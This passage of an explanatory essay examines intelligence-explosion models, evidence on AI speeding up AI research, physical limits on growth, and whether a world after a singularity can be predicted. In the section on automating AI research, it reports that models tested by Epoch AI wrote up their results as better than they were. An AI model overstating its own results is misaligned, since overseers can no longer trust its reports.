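Suppose the ceiling is a million times the starting level, β is 0.5 and λ/β is 1.2. The doubling time falls from a year to about four months, then starts to lengthen when efficiency reaches only one-eleventh of the ceiling. Efficiency reaches half the ceiling after almost 11 years, compared with 20 for a logistic curve with the same start. It goes from 10% to 90% of the ceiling in 21 months, while the logistic takes more than six years.

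The result is a steep S-curve that never reaches infinity. Its steepness depends on both λ/β and the distance to the ceiling. If λ/β is 1.5, software doubles about every three weeks at its fastest. If the ceiling is only ten times the starting level, the doubling time barely shortens before growth begins to slow. Nobody knows how far current AI software is from its ceiling, so even a firm estimate of λ/β would not show how large an explosion could be.

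### Would more intelligence bring diminishing returns?

In 2012, the philosophers Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti proposed a "slowdown hypothesis". They accepted that human-like AI might be possible but argued that the recent history of AI and neuroscience pointed to slower progress rather than an explosion.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a reply printed with their chapter, objected that evolution shows no such pattern. Evolution took far less time to get from early human ancestors to modern humans than from the first brains to those ancestors, not a hundred times as long. Human brains also produced all later technology without being able to redesign themselves, whereas an AI could use its gains to improve its own design. He argued that an explosion would be avoided only if returns fell sharply just after AI passed the human level.

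The evolutionary record is good evidence against a steep rise in difficulty below the human level. It is weaker evidence about difficulty above that level, since AI researchers may face limits that evolution did not, such as the supply of chips. Yudkowsky's demand for a sudden fall in returns is also too strong, because in the model an explosion fails whenever λ/β is below 1, which can be the case from the start.

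Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats the size of the returns as an open question and compares it to a nuclear chain reaction. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. He describes three possible outcomes for AI:

- *Fizzle* (k below 1). Each gain requires exponentially more computing, so an AI that works on itself soon gets almost nowhere. Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish little more than one.
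- *Combustion* (k slightly above 1). AI gradually speeds up the world economy, and no single system contributes more than a small part of the progress.
- *Explosion* (k far above 1). An AI improves its own software and hardware so quickly that it soon leaves human abilities behind.

The fizzle scenario has not matched events well so far. In that scenario, Moore's law ends because buyers have little use for faster chips, but companies have spent more and more on chips for AI.

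In both a reactor and AI research, the speed of growth also depends on how long each round takes, as well as on the size of the returns. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It rose so slowly because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. With the same k but no delay, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. For AI, a round might take days if only the software changes, months if it requires a large training run, and years if it requires a new chip factory.

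In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that defenders of an intelligence explosion, in which self-improving AI becomes orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, have not met their burden of proof. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold rise would take twenty years, so defenders usually assume faster growth. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence rises a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad says such an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence, and cites von Foerster's population curve as a warning.

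He also compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easiest fish first. Each billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the US in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s.

Such examples show that β is above zero, but models of an explosion already allow for that. An explosion depends on whether the number of researchers grows fast enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find. Thorstad has a stronger argument when he says that growth must stay fast over many orders of magnitude. The ratio λ/β may change, and an explosion that starts with a ratio of 1.2 will fade if the ratio later falls to 0.8.

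Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson answer such criticisms in *Rebooting the Singularity*. They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and almost as worrying for safety. They also present evidence that machine learning could meet the stronger growth assumptions.

In the model, a burst of progress does not require λ/β to be above 1. Suppose λ is 0.4 and β is 0.5, so the ratio is 0.8, and software efficiency is doubling once a year. If automation suddenly multiplied research labour by 1,000, progress would become about 16 times as fast. Growth would then slow, but efficiency would still rise a thousandfold in eleven months. Without the extra labour, the same gain would take more than fourteen years. So even if Thorstad is right that growth will not accelerate for long, the world could have less than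 a year to adjust to a very large change.

### How much does AI speed up AI research?

AI was already doing a substantial amount of research work by late 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

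These figures measure how much work AI can take over, not how much faster research goes. Suppose the tasks represented all research and agents finished their 46% instantly. People would still have to do the other 54%, so research would go at most 1.85 times as fast, unless agents also helped with those tasks. In a September report with the same main title, OpenAI cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with its measures of activity.

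The spending figures are more relevant to Alexander's argument. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. The company is already turning money into research labour on a large scale, although a dollar spent on AI may buy much less progress than a dollar spent on a good researcher.

Google DeepMind looked for an overall speed-up and found no significant one, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed an unusually good result from one new model to more computing power and organisational investment. But in November one of its leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said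 AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported. The October finding deserves more weight than his statement because it rests on a measured trend, though the effect may have become noticeable only later.

METR's assessment of Anthropic, by contrast, found that progress had roughly doubled in speed and attributed most of the change to AI. Both results could be right, because the companies may use AI differently and they measure progress in different ways.

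*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated their results. The test covered only one problem, but it suggests that AI was much better at carrying out research than at finding the most valuable ideas. If people still have to supply those ideas, they limit how fast AI can improve AI.

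Forecasters disagree widely about when AI will take over AI research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reports that every contributor thinks AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. These forecasts are judgements about timing and do not measure λ/β.

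### What would show that the ratio is above 1?

The clearest evidence on whether λ/β is above 1 would come from a company where AI did nearly all the research on a fixed number of chips. If each doubling of software efficiency then took less time than the one before, the ratio would be above 1. A doubling in the pace of research, such as METR found, would not be enough to show this, because adding AI labour speeds up research whatever the ratio is, and progress could then slow again as improvements got harder.

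No company is close to these conditions. People still contribute to most of the work, and the supply of chips keeps growing, so faster progress may reflect more computing power. Companies could for now publish the growth rates of software efficiency and of total research labour, human and AI. If efficiency grew faster than labour for several years at a steady pace, the ratio would probably be above 1. Companies would first have to remove the effect of extra chips and find a way to compare AI labour with human labour.

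Even under ideal conditions, acceleration would be hard to detect at first. With β at 0.5 and λ/β at 1.2, each doubling would take only 7% less time than the last. The uncertainty in current measurements is larger than that: the 95% range for the doubling time of METR's time horizons extends about 20% either side of the central estimate. The doubling time would halve only after ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement.

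## How soon must growth end, and how much of the future is plateau?

Economic growth at today's rate can't continue for another 10,000 years, and faster growth would have to end sooner. If civilisation then survives for hundreds of millions of years, it will spend nearly all of its history on a plateau. This conclusion follows from the size of the galaxy and the speed of light, so it doesn't depend on a fitted ceiling or nested S-curves. But it doesn't show how advanced the plateau will be, or whether a singularity will come first.

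### Several world economies per atom

The philanthropist Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, supposes that the world economy keeps growing by 2% a year, roughly the recent rate in rich countries. It then doubles every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it has grown by a factor of:

1.02^8,200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

The Milky Way contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, even on a high estimate of its mass, and getting beyond it within 8,200 years would require travelling faster than light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

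Faster growth reaches the same limit sooner. An economy could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for about 20. Hanson considered a fourth growth mode possible, in which the economy would double every one or two weeks. At that rate it would reach the limit in about five to ten years.

Growth would run out of energy before it ran out of atoms. In *Limits to economic growth*, the physicist Thomas Murphy (2022) starts from the world's present power use of 18 terawatts and assumes it grows tenfold each century, or about 2.3% a year. In just over 400 years, power use would exceed all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and in 1,300 years it would exceed the Sun's entire output. After another 1,100 years, it would exceed the combined output of all the stars in the Milky Way, which even light takes 100,000 years to cross.

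Fusion or another new energy source would not help on Earth, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. At the same growth rate, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. Solar power avoids most of this problem, since the sunlight would have warmed the planet anyway, but the supply of sunlight would then limit growth.

### Why expanding into space doesn't help for long

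Suppose a civilisation spreads in all directions at the speed of light, c. After t years it has reached a sphere with this volume:

V = (4/3)π(ct)³

Dividing the yearly increase in V by V gives a growth rate of 3/t. If matter is spread evenly, available resources grow at that rate too.

| Years since expansion began | Growth in reachable volume per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 26 years |
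| 1,000 | 0.3% | 260 years |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 2,600 years |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 260,000 years |

An economy that needs resources in proportion to its size can't grow at a steady percentage under this law. At 3% a year, the boundary of settled space would have to move faster than light once it was 100 light years away. Singularity Weblog's *Limiting Factors* estimates that an economy starting from one planet would reach this point in about 300 years. That is about right, although the article inverts the density of stars, giving 280 per cubic light year instead of one per 280 cubic light years. Growth within the Milky Way is even more limited, because the galaxy is a thin disc and the number of stars within reach soon grows more slowly than the cube of distance.

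Even the cubic law eventually fails, because the accelerating expansion of the universe is moving distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Krauss and Starkman (2004) calculate in *Universal Limits on Computation* that a civilisation could never collect more than about 3.5 × 10^67 joules in one place. If its power use kept growing at Murphy's rate, the civilisation would use up that total in about 4,500 years, even if the energy could arrive in time.

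### How much better can computers get?

*Landauer's bound* is the minimum energy a computer must give off as heat when it erases one bit of information:

energy per bit = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, one joule can erase about 3 × 10^20 bits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note, assumes ten erasures for each 8-bit operation, which allows 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Chips at the time performed about 10^13, so their efficiency could improve by about six orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

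Forethought also estimates how far better software and more chips could raise *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for software efficiency. The table converts these estimates into years at one doubling a year and at one every 1.7 years, the doubling time Epoch AI measured for price-performance.

| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude | Years at one doubling a year | Years at one doubling every 1.7 years |
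|---|---|---|---|
| Today's type of chip | 2 | 7 | 11 |
| Chips that reach Landauer's bound | 6 | 20 | 34 |
| Software | 12 | 40 | 68 |
| Software and chips together | 18 | 60 | 102 |
| Also more chips, powered on Earth | 23 | 76 | 130 |
| Also more chips, powered by the whole Sun | 32 | 106 | 181 |

A century of yearly doublings multiplies a quantity by 2^100, or about 10^30, enough to cover nearly everything in the table. The software figure is the least certain. Forethought guessed that training GPT-6, then unreleased, would take five orders of magnitude more computation than a human lifetime of learning. It then added four to ten more orders of magnitude because brains are probably far from the best possible learners.

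The computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, much faster than either rate in the table. At that pace, the 11 orders of magnitude of growth that Forethought allows for better chips and Earth-based power would be used up in about sixteen years.

The physicist Seth Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, found a much higher ceiling by calculating how fast a one-kilogram computer could run if it used all its mass as energy for computation. Quantum mechanics limits a system with energy E to 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. With E = mc², the limit is 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

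Such a computer would be a plasma at a billion degrees. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the output of the Sun. Lloyd thinks ordinary matter, storing one bit on each atomic nucleus, could reach about 10^40 operations per second.

Kurzweil expects computing to grow exponentially until it "saturates" the universe, but he concedes that matter and energy will become an issue within a couple of centuries. His curve reaches Lloyd's limits sooner than that. If $1,000 buys a one-kilogram computer, the curve passes the limit for ordinary matter in about 2075 and the ultimate limit in about 2090. To stay on the curve in 2100, $1,000 would have to buy about 40,000 tonnes of ultimate computers. With Epoch AI's doubling time, the two dates move to about 2170 and 2230, which fit Kurzweil's "couple of centuries" much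 better.

Using the whole reachable universe postpones the end of growth by only a few centuries. Krauss and Starkman calculate that a civilisation could process at most 1.35 × 10^120 bits in its entire future, and conclude that Moore's law can't last more than 600 years. Reaching 10^120 bits from a single bit takes about 400 doublings, or 600 years at eighteen months each. According to *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation*, all human-made computers had performed some 10^30 operations by about 2007, so about 100 of the 400 doublings had already happened.

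### Nearly all of a long future

A civilisation that grows for 10,000 years and lasts a billion spends 0.001% of its time growing. A billion years is a reasonable assumption if people settle other star systems. Even if they never leave the Earth, they could survive for some 500 million years before the brightening Sun makes the planet too hot, as Tarsney notes in *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. The growth phase would then fill 0.002% of the total, and a phase ten times longer would fill only 0.02%.

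In this argument, technology and growth rates plateau, but a civilisation's size can keep increasing. A civilisation expanding at the speed of light through evenly spread matter would control 10^15 times as much of it after a billion years as after 10,000. That is 50 doublings, but the last would take about 200 million years. The plateau would eventually end too. Krauss and Starkman argue in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that life can't be eternal if consciousness is a form of computation, because any civilisation can recover only a finite amount of information.

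The argument also assumes survival. Suppose civilisation has a 99% chance of ending within 1,000 years, while it is still growing, and a 1% chance of lasting a billion years. More than 99.9% of the expected years of civilisation are then on a plateau, yet the chance of ever reaching one is only 1%. It is therefore much safer to claim that a long future would be mostly plateau than to claim that our future will be.

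The argument also doesn't establish how high the plateau is. Magnus Vinding's essay *The future of growth* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2017) describes a scenario in which economic growth peaked around 1965 and declines as gradually as it rose. Growth falls to 1% a year by 2082 and 0.13% by 2992, when the world economy is 32 times as large as in 2012. Forethought's highest ceiling is 10^32 times present effective compute. Both futures end in a plateau, but superhuman machines might never appear in Vinding's scenario and would probably appear early in Forethought's.

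Karnofsky considers a gradual slowdown less likely than an explosion, because growth has accelerated over the long run. The slowdown since the 1960s makes his conclusion less certain, and physical limits are equally compatible with both outcomes.

### Can value grow without more matter?

One reply is that the value an economy produces doesn't have to take up space. On Econlib (2009), the economist Bryan Caplan made this objection to Hanson's version of the argument, pointing to the virtual reality he expected within a century, where a palace would need hardly more material than a hut.

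Karnofsky, in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, accepts that such growth is possible in theory and asks what it would involve. He imagines that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as a year of today's world output, that a person could have a whole year of such seconds, and that every atom in the galaxy could be such a person. At 2% growth, the economy would reach that total in 9,150 years. (He counts ten times too many seconds in a year, but correcting that shortens the time by only about 120 years.) After another 1,200 years of growth, each of those years of life would have to be worth about 20 billion times as much.

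The comparison with atoms doesn't prove that growth has a limit, though it makes endless growth seem absurd. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *This Can't Go On* points out that finding the comparison intuitive doesn't show where the physical limit is. There are vastly more ways to arrange matter than there are atoms. Lloyd's kilogram could store about 10^31 bits, so it has about 2^(10^31) possible states, and physics doesn't determine how much more people could value the best state than an ordinary one.

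Murphy offers an economic argument instead. If physical production stopped growing when it made up half the economy, while total output still grew tenfold a century, physical goods would make up 5% of the economy after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Food and energy would become almost free relative to income, and one rich person could buy the entire supply and raise the price. Murphy concludes that prices would stop falling well before then, and that growth would stop too.

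Murphy's argument is weaker than it looks. Food's share of spending has fallen greatly in rich countries without anyone buying up the supply, and anyone who tried would drive up the price. But that share fell while farms were producing more food. If supply were fixed and richer people still wanted larger homes and more travel, they would bid up the price of materials and energy, and Murphy could be right. The outcome depends on what people want, which physics can't determine.

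This reply does little to help Kurzweil, because his law concerns measures such as calculations per dollar. People may value a calculation more, but that doesn't increase how many calculations a joule can power, and virtual palaces still need computers. Economic output might therefore keep growing on a technological plateau, which is a reason not to use it to judge whether technology has stopped improving.

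### What if the physics is wrong?

Scientists have revised limits on computing before. In the 1950s von Neumann speculated that every logical operation must give off at least kT ln 2 of heat. According to Lloyd, Rolf Landauer showed that only operations that lose information must do so, and Charles Bennett found in 1973 that a computer can carry out any calculation without losing information. Such a *reversible* computer could in principle exceed Forethought's ceiling for chips, though it would still give off heat when correcting errors.

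But a higher ceiling would add little time. If the true limit were a million times higher than physicists think, yearly doubling would last another 20 years and 2% growth about another 700. Raising the limit by a factor of 10^30 would add a century of yearly doubling or about 3,500 years of 2% growth. For growth to continue forever, new physics would have to provide resources that grow exponentially without end. Nobody can rule that out, but nothing we now know supports a forecast that depends on it.

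### Bostrom's four futures

Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, sorts long-term futures into four families:

- *Extinction.* Humanity dies out, and this is permanent. Bostrom thought it misguided to put the risk of an existential disaster below 25%, which includes disasters that permanently ruin humanity's prospects without killing everyone.
- *Recurrent collapse.* Civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. Bostrom thinks the cycle would eventually end in extinction or a breakthrough. If each cycle had a 10% chance of being the last, the chance of still being in the pattern after 50 cycles would be about 0.5%.
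- *Plateau.* Technology stays near its present level, or advances somewhat further and stops before it fundamentally changes human life.
- *Posthumanity.* Technology brings a radical change in the human condition, such as far longer lives or a vastly larger population.

Bostrom considers the third family unlikely, but he uses "plateau" only for a halt at a low level. A posthuman civilisation could also stop advancing, at a much higher level. He conjectures that if research never effectively ceases, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. They would then reach *technological maturity*, his term for having nearly all the capabilities that physics allows an advanced civilisation, with little left to invent. His doubts about a low plateau are therefore compatible with the argument from duration.

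Bostrom rejects physics as a reason technology would stop permanently near today's level, because known laws appear to allow far more advanced technology. He also doubts that difficulty would be enough to stop it. If people can manage each step in turn, difficulty only delays progress, and a barrier would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology, AI and every other route.

The argument about difficulty assumes there is enough time. If the first step took a century and each later step took ten times as long as the one before, eight steps would take 1.1 billion years, longer than the Earth will remain habitable. Every step would be possible, but a civilisation confined to the Earth would never finish them. Bostrom's conclusion holds only if the steps don't get harder that quickly, or if better tools and more researchers make up for the added difficulty.

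People might also decide to stop. Bostrom replies that such a decision would have to bind every country and underground group for tens of thousands of years or more. If a government enforced it with mind control or total surveillance, those technologies might change human life enough for it to count as posthuman. He still thinks a plateau is somewhat more likely to last than repeated collapse, because a very stable political system could preserve the status quo by surveilling and controlling its population.

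## Can a world after a singularity be reasoned about?

People can reason about a world after a singularity, but mainly about what would be impossible there, because the laws of physics and the arithmetic of growth and competition would still hold. It is much harder to say what minds greater than ours would want, and harder still what living among them would be like. Vernor Vinge's claim that such a future is unknowable is therefore too strong, but the milder version he defended in 1998 is reasonable.

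### What Vinge claimed

In 1993, Vinge argued that technology would soon create minds greater than human ones, and that people would then have to discard their models of the future. Such minds would differ from us as much as we differ from other animals, so he could offer only an analogy with the rise of humankind as a guide. Science-fiction writers had already met this problem. They had once set galactic empires millions of years ahead, but now they felt "an opaque wall across the future" and could not see far enough to imagine even interplanetary empires.

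Vinge distinguished "weakly superhuman" minds, which are human-like but run faster, from "strongly superhuman" minds, which would think in ways that ours cannot. People could presumably follow a weakly superhuman mind's reasoning if they had enough time. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight in a thousand years of dog life. His claim that people cannot reason about a world after a singularity is most plausible for strongly superhuman minds.

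The idea is now usually called the *event horizon*, after the boundary of a black hole, from which no light escapes. The phrase is not in the 1993 essay, but Vinge later accepted it. In a 2008 interview printed in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), he placed himself "more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than most people.

### Four reasons a forecast might fail

People give at least four reasons why forecasts would fail at a singularity, and each would rule out something different.

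*An equation reaches infinity.* The hyperbola in the first section, 100/(100 − t), has no value in year 100, and in year 101 it gives −100. That formula can't be used from year 100 on, but another model may still work. Von Foerster's population curve becomes infinite in November 2026, and demographers can still forecast the population of 2027. In his replies to critics in 1998, Vinge denied that his singularity involved anything infinite. He had borrowed the word for a place where a simple model fails and a more complicated one must replace it.

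*Events move too fast.* If progress became a thousand times faster, twenty years' worth would take about a week. Nobody could predict when individual inventions would arrive, and governments could not respond in time. But the end result might still be predictable, just as a chemist can calculate how much energy a firework will release without following its molecules. How fast change seems also depends on the observer. Vinge recalled Hans Moravec telling him in 1982 that he would not call the change a singularity, because he intended to "ride that curve" and expected to understand it as it happened. This argument applies only to people who can improve their own minds quickly enough to keep up.

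*Smarter minds have unknown aims.* If so, we couldn't forecast what they would do with their abilities, but we might still forecast what they could not do, and what they would do because it helps with almost any aim.

*We lack the concepts.* A scholar in 1500 might have guessed that people would one day send messages faster, but could not have forecast a software update. If we similarly lack the concepts for a world after a singularity, we cannot describe it in detail and perhaps cannot judge it morally. Vinge expected superhuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves. He thought human ideas of good and evil would not fit such minds, because those ideas assume separate, lasting individuals. Some predictions need no new concepts, though. The scholar could have correctly predicted that people in 2000 would need to eat.

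In 2001, Kurzweil answered the event-horizon argument by saying that people can think abstractly enough to make meaningful statements about life after the singularity. In his 2005 book, he pointed out that physicists draw conclusions about the inside of a black hole without having been there. The comparison only partly helps his case, because physicists can apply a well-tested theory of gravity on both sides of the horizon, and nobody has an equally good theory of minds. His answer therefore works for the physical limits of computers, but not for the claim he considered most important. He claimed that the new intelligence would continue to represent human civilisation, which depends on what that intelligence would want.

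### The 1998 debate

Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to contribute to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen commented, Vinge replied, and two weeks of open discussion followed on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. The most common objection was to Vinge's claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. Vinge was used to a different objection, the doubt that machines could ever match human minds.

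Nick Bostrom separated three claims that are often called "the singularity": that progress becomes extremely fast, that superintelligence appears, and that the result is unpredictable. He doubted the third even if the other two were true. The third claim means that we know little about the future after a singularity and that nobody could find out more. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make a singularity go well, since they could not tell which present actions would help.

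Bostrom then predicted that a superintelligence would settle space in a growing sphere whose edge moved at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He thought several independent agents might not end up competing, but if they did, some of their behaviour would be predictable from economic theory. He also suggested that the builders' values would determine a superintelligence's goals. If influential people at the time were likely to hold only a few kinds of values, the future would have only a few possible "tracks", each ending in a world with as much as possible of whatever the winning values favoured.

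Bostrom conceded that even on a known track, it might be hard to calculate, for example, which arrangement of matter would contain the most pleasure, or to imagine what living there would feel like. A person could therefore predict an agent's behaviour without understanding its experience. The argument is weakest where it infers the machine's values from its builders' values. Bostrom allowed that a serious mistake could give a superintelligence values that its builders never intended. If such mistakes are common, there may be far more than a few possible tracks.

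Hanson objected to Vinge's suggestion that we would understand superhuman minds no better than goldfish understand us. He argued that goldfish fail because they cannot think abstractly at all, not because they are a certain distance below us on a scale of intelligence. People have general languages and several sciences of mind, and groups of people already manage systems too complex for any one of them to understand. He expected our view of the future to fade gradually, with no sharp boundary.

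Hanson also argued that economics would still apply. A rise in intelligence makes some kinds of work cheaper, as other inventions do. That raises output once, but does not by itself make the economy grow faster from then on. He observed that computers had made engineers more productive for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because design had also become harder. Economics alone doesn't settle whether he is right about growth. In the model of AI research in an earlier section, he is right if improvements get harder to find faster than they add research capacity, but not otherwise.

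Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, pointed out that predictability is a matter of degree. Nobody could be certain who would win the 1996 US presidential election, but the evidence made a Bill Clinton victory very likely. Nielsen also gave an example of how people can learn about technologies they cannot yet describe. In 1982 two groups used only basic facts that physicists had known since the 1920s to show that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, a limit that applies to any machine a superhuman mind might build.

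Another participant, Hal Finney, considered how insects deal with people. A butterfly avoids large animals, and this rule works reasonably well on humans even though the butterfly does not understand them. People might likewise predict some behaviour of superhuman minds without following their thoughts. But such a rule may cover little, since avoiding every human hand does not protect a butterfly from pesticides, which can matter much more to its survival.

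Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument against Hanson. He restated his claim more mildly, saying that superhuman intelligence would lead to progress that is "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He even described a superhuman being whose conscious part might be no deeper than a person's, while its unconscious processes gave it extraordinarily good intuitions. In *Singularity*, a message to the mailing list, Hanson (1998) accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and found little to object to in the new wording.

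The milder claim is easier to defend because people can know a good deal about something even if they understand it less well than before. But Vinge said his intuition still favoured the stronger claim, and in 2008 he again compared people to goldfish.

### Why the three schools conflict

Yudkowsky (2007) gives each of his three schools of singularity thought a core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
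|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction. | Only a mind as smart as a superhuman one could know what it would do, so the future is absolutely unpredictable. |
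| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can create still smarter ones, which closes a feedback loop. | The loop quickly produces minds orders of magnitude more powerful than human ones, before it meets physical limits. |

The core claims support one another. Accelerating technology could produce smarter minds, which could speed up technology further and make the future very strange. But Yudkowsky argues that the strong claims tend to contradict one another. Extending Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, means predicting a future that is unpredictable under the strong event-horizon claim. It also assumes that progress will keep to a pace set by human researchers, while the strong explosion claim implies much faster progress.

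The other two strong claims also conflict. If the future were absolutely unpredictable, nobody could know that the feedback loop would produce vastly more powerful minds instead of stalling. Kurzweil, Vinge and Good therefore don't corroborate one another. If computing stayed on a smooth curve for decades after machines took over chip design, that would support Kurzweil's strong claim and count against the other two.

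### Predicting the win without the moves

Yudkowsky illustrates the strong event-horizon claim with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played at its level. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he explains why the result can still be predictable. If the world champion Garry Kasparov plays an ordinary grandmaster, a weak player can't guess either side's moves but can still expect Kasparov to win.

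Chess ratings put a number on this expectation. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Kasparov's highest rating was 2851, and players need to reach 2500 to become grandmasters. Against an opponent rated 2500, the formula gives him an expected score of about 88 points from 100 games. It relies on past results and on the assumption that both players want to win, and uses no information about moves or openings.

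That assumption is essential. If Kasparov were playing a child and wanted to lose without the child noticing, his skill would make a loss more likely. Yudkowsky says he can predict the outcome because he knows Kasparov's goal. He makes the same point with the example of a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he knows where they will end up.

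One commenter on the essay finds nothing strange in predicting an outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it. A person who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on. But the system must also be powerful enough to overcome whatever pushes the other way. A small heater in a blizzard will not bring the room to 20°C, even with the thermostat set correctly.

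Chess is also easier to reason about than the real world because its rules fix the possible results in advance. In the real world, a superhuman mind might bring about a result nobody had considered. Even if people knew its aim, such as reducing suffering, they might not foresee its method, which could matter more to them than the aim.

Another commenter mentions a pinball, which will almost certainly end up in the hole at the bottom of the machine, whatever path it takes. The ball has no goal, but gravity and the shape of the table are enough to predict where it will end up. People can therefore predict an outcome without knowing the intermediate steps, either from an agent's aim and ability or from constraints that apply whatever the aim. Constraints are the better guide when a mind's aims are unknown.

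### Roden's disconnection thesis

The philosopher David Roden doubts that people could predict the most important features of posthuman minds in advance. *The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden 2013) begins with the "Wide Human", a network that includes people, their languages and institutions, their domestic animals, and technologies as simple as toothbrushes. He holds that a descendant of this network, which could be a machine, is posthuman if and only if either technical change has taken it out of the network, so that it can function independently, or it descends from something that left in this way.

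The definition does not specify what posthumans would be like, and they need not be more intelligent than people. Roden imagines beings that share thoughts directly and no longer use language, so they might no longer have beliefs that a sentence could express. Posthumans could separate from human society as a new species separates from an old one, perhaps gradually.

Roden argues that nobody can be sure a technology could cause such a separation until a working version exists. He concludes that a separation is probably *emergent* in the sense that people can't infer it from the starting conditions and can discover it only by letting the process run. If so, nobody could predict its morally important features before it happened, though people might then be able to predict later separations of the same type.

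He does not think posthumans would have to remain incomprehensible. Since he rejects the idea of a fixed human nature, he sees no fixed limit on what people could learn to understand, perhaps with help from beings who can think in both human and posthuman ways. But his view has the uncomfortable consequence that if people can judge posthuman lives only after those lives exist, they have a reason to create some to find out, even though the result might be terrible.

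Roden (2018), in *Disconnection at the Limit*, considers a more extreme case, a "hyperplastic" agent that can make arbitrarily small changes to its own structure. If beliefs and desires depend on an agent's physical state but nobody can infer them from it, the agent could never work out what it would believe or want after its next change. The ideas of belief and desire would then be useless to the agent and to anyone trying to interpret it, and people might not even recognise it as an agent. Roden admits that a high degree of hyperplasticity may be impossible, and uses the case to show how narrow our idea of an agent might be.

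An outcome can be unpredictable in the way he describes and still have firm limits. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, simple rules turn the squares of a grid on or off at each step, depending on their neighbours. People have no general shortcut for working out what a complicated pattern will become, so they have to run it. But activity can't spread by more than one square per step, so after 1,000 steps, every square more than 1,000 squares from the original pattern is still off, whatever the pattern has done.

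### What would constrain any agent?

Physics sets the firmest limits. A hyperplastic agent would still need energy to change its structure and could not send signals faster than light, whether or not it had beliefs. The limits on computing and expansion in the previous section also come from physics, so they apply to it too. Physicists may have some of the laws wrong, but that doesn't depend on how intelligent or strange the agent is.

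Scarcity also has predictable effects. The economist Gary Becker showed in 1962 that even people who choose at random tend to buy less of something when its price rises. Suppose a buyer has a budget B, divides it at random between two goods and pays a price p for the first. On average, half the budget goes on each good, so:

average amount of the first good = B / (2p)

If the price doubles, the average amount bought halves, even though the buyer has no preferences. This strengthens Hanson's case for economics, because it shows that some economic results don't depend on human psychology. But Becker's result assumes that the buyer has to pay. An agent strong enough to take what it wants has no such budget, and an agent that wants very little may not face scarcity.

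Competition can favour certain behaviour even among agents with no aims. Suppose one agent in a million copies itself at 2% a year and the rest at 1%. If nothing else changes, the faster type makes up half the total after about 1,400 years. An observer could predict this from the growth rates without interpreting either type. Bacteria, which have no aims, have spread across the Earth in much this way.

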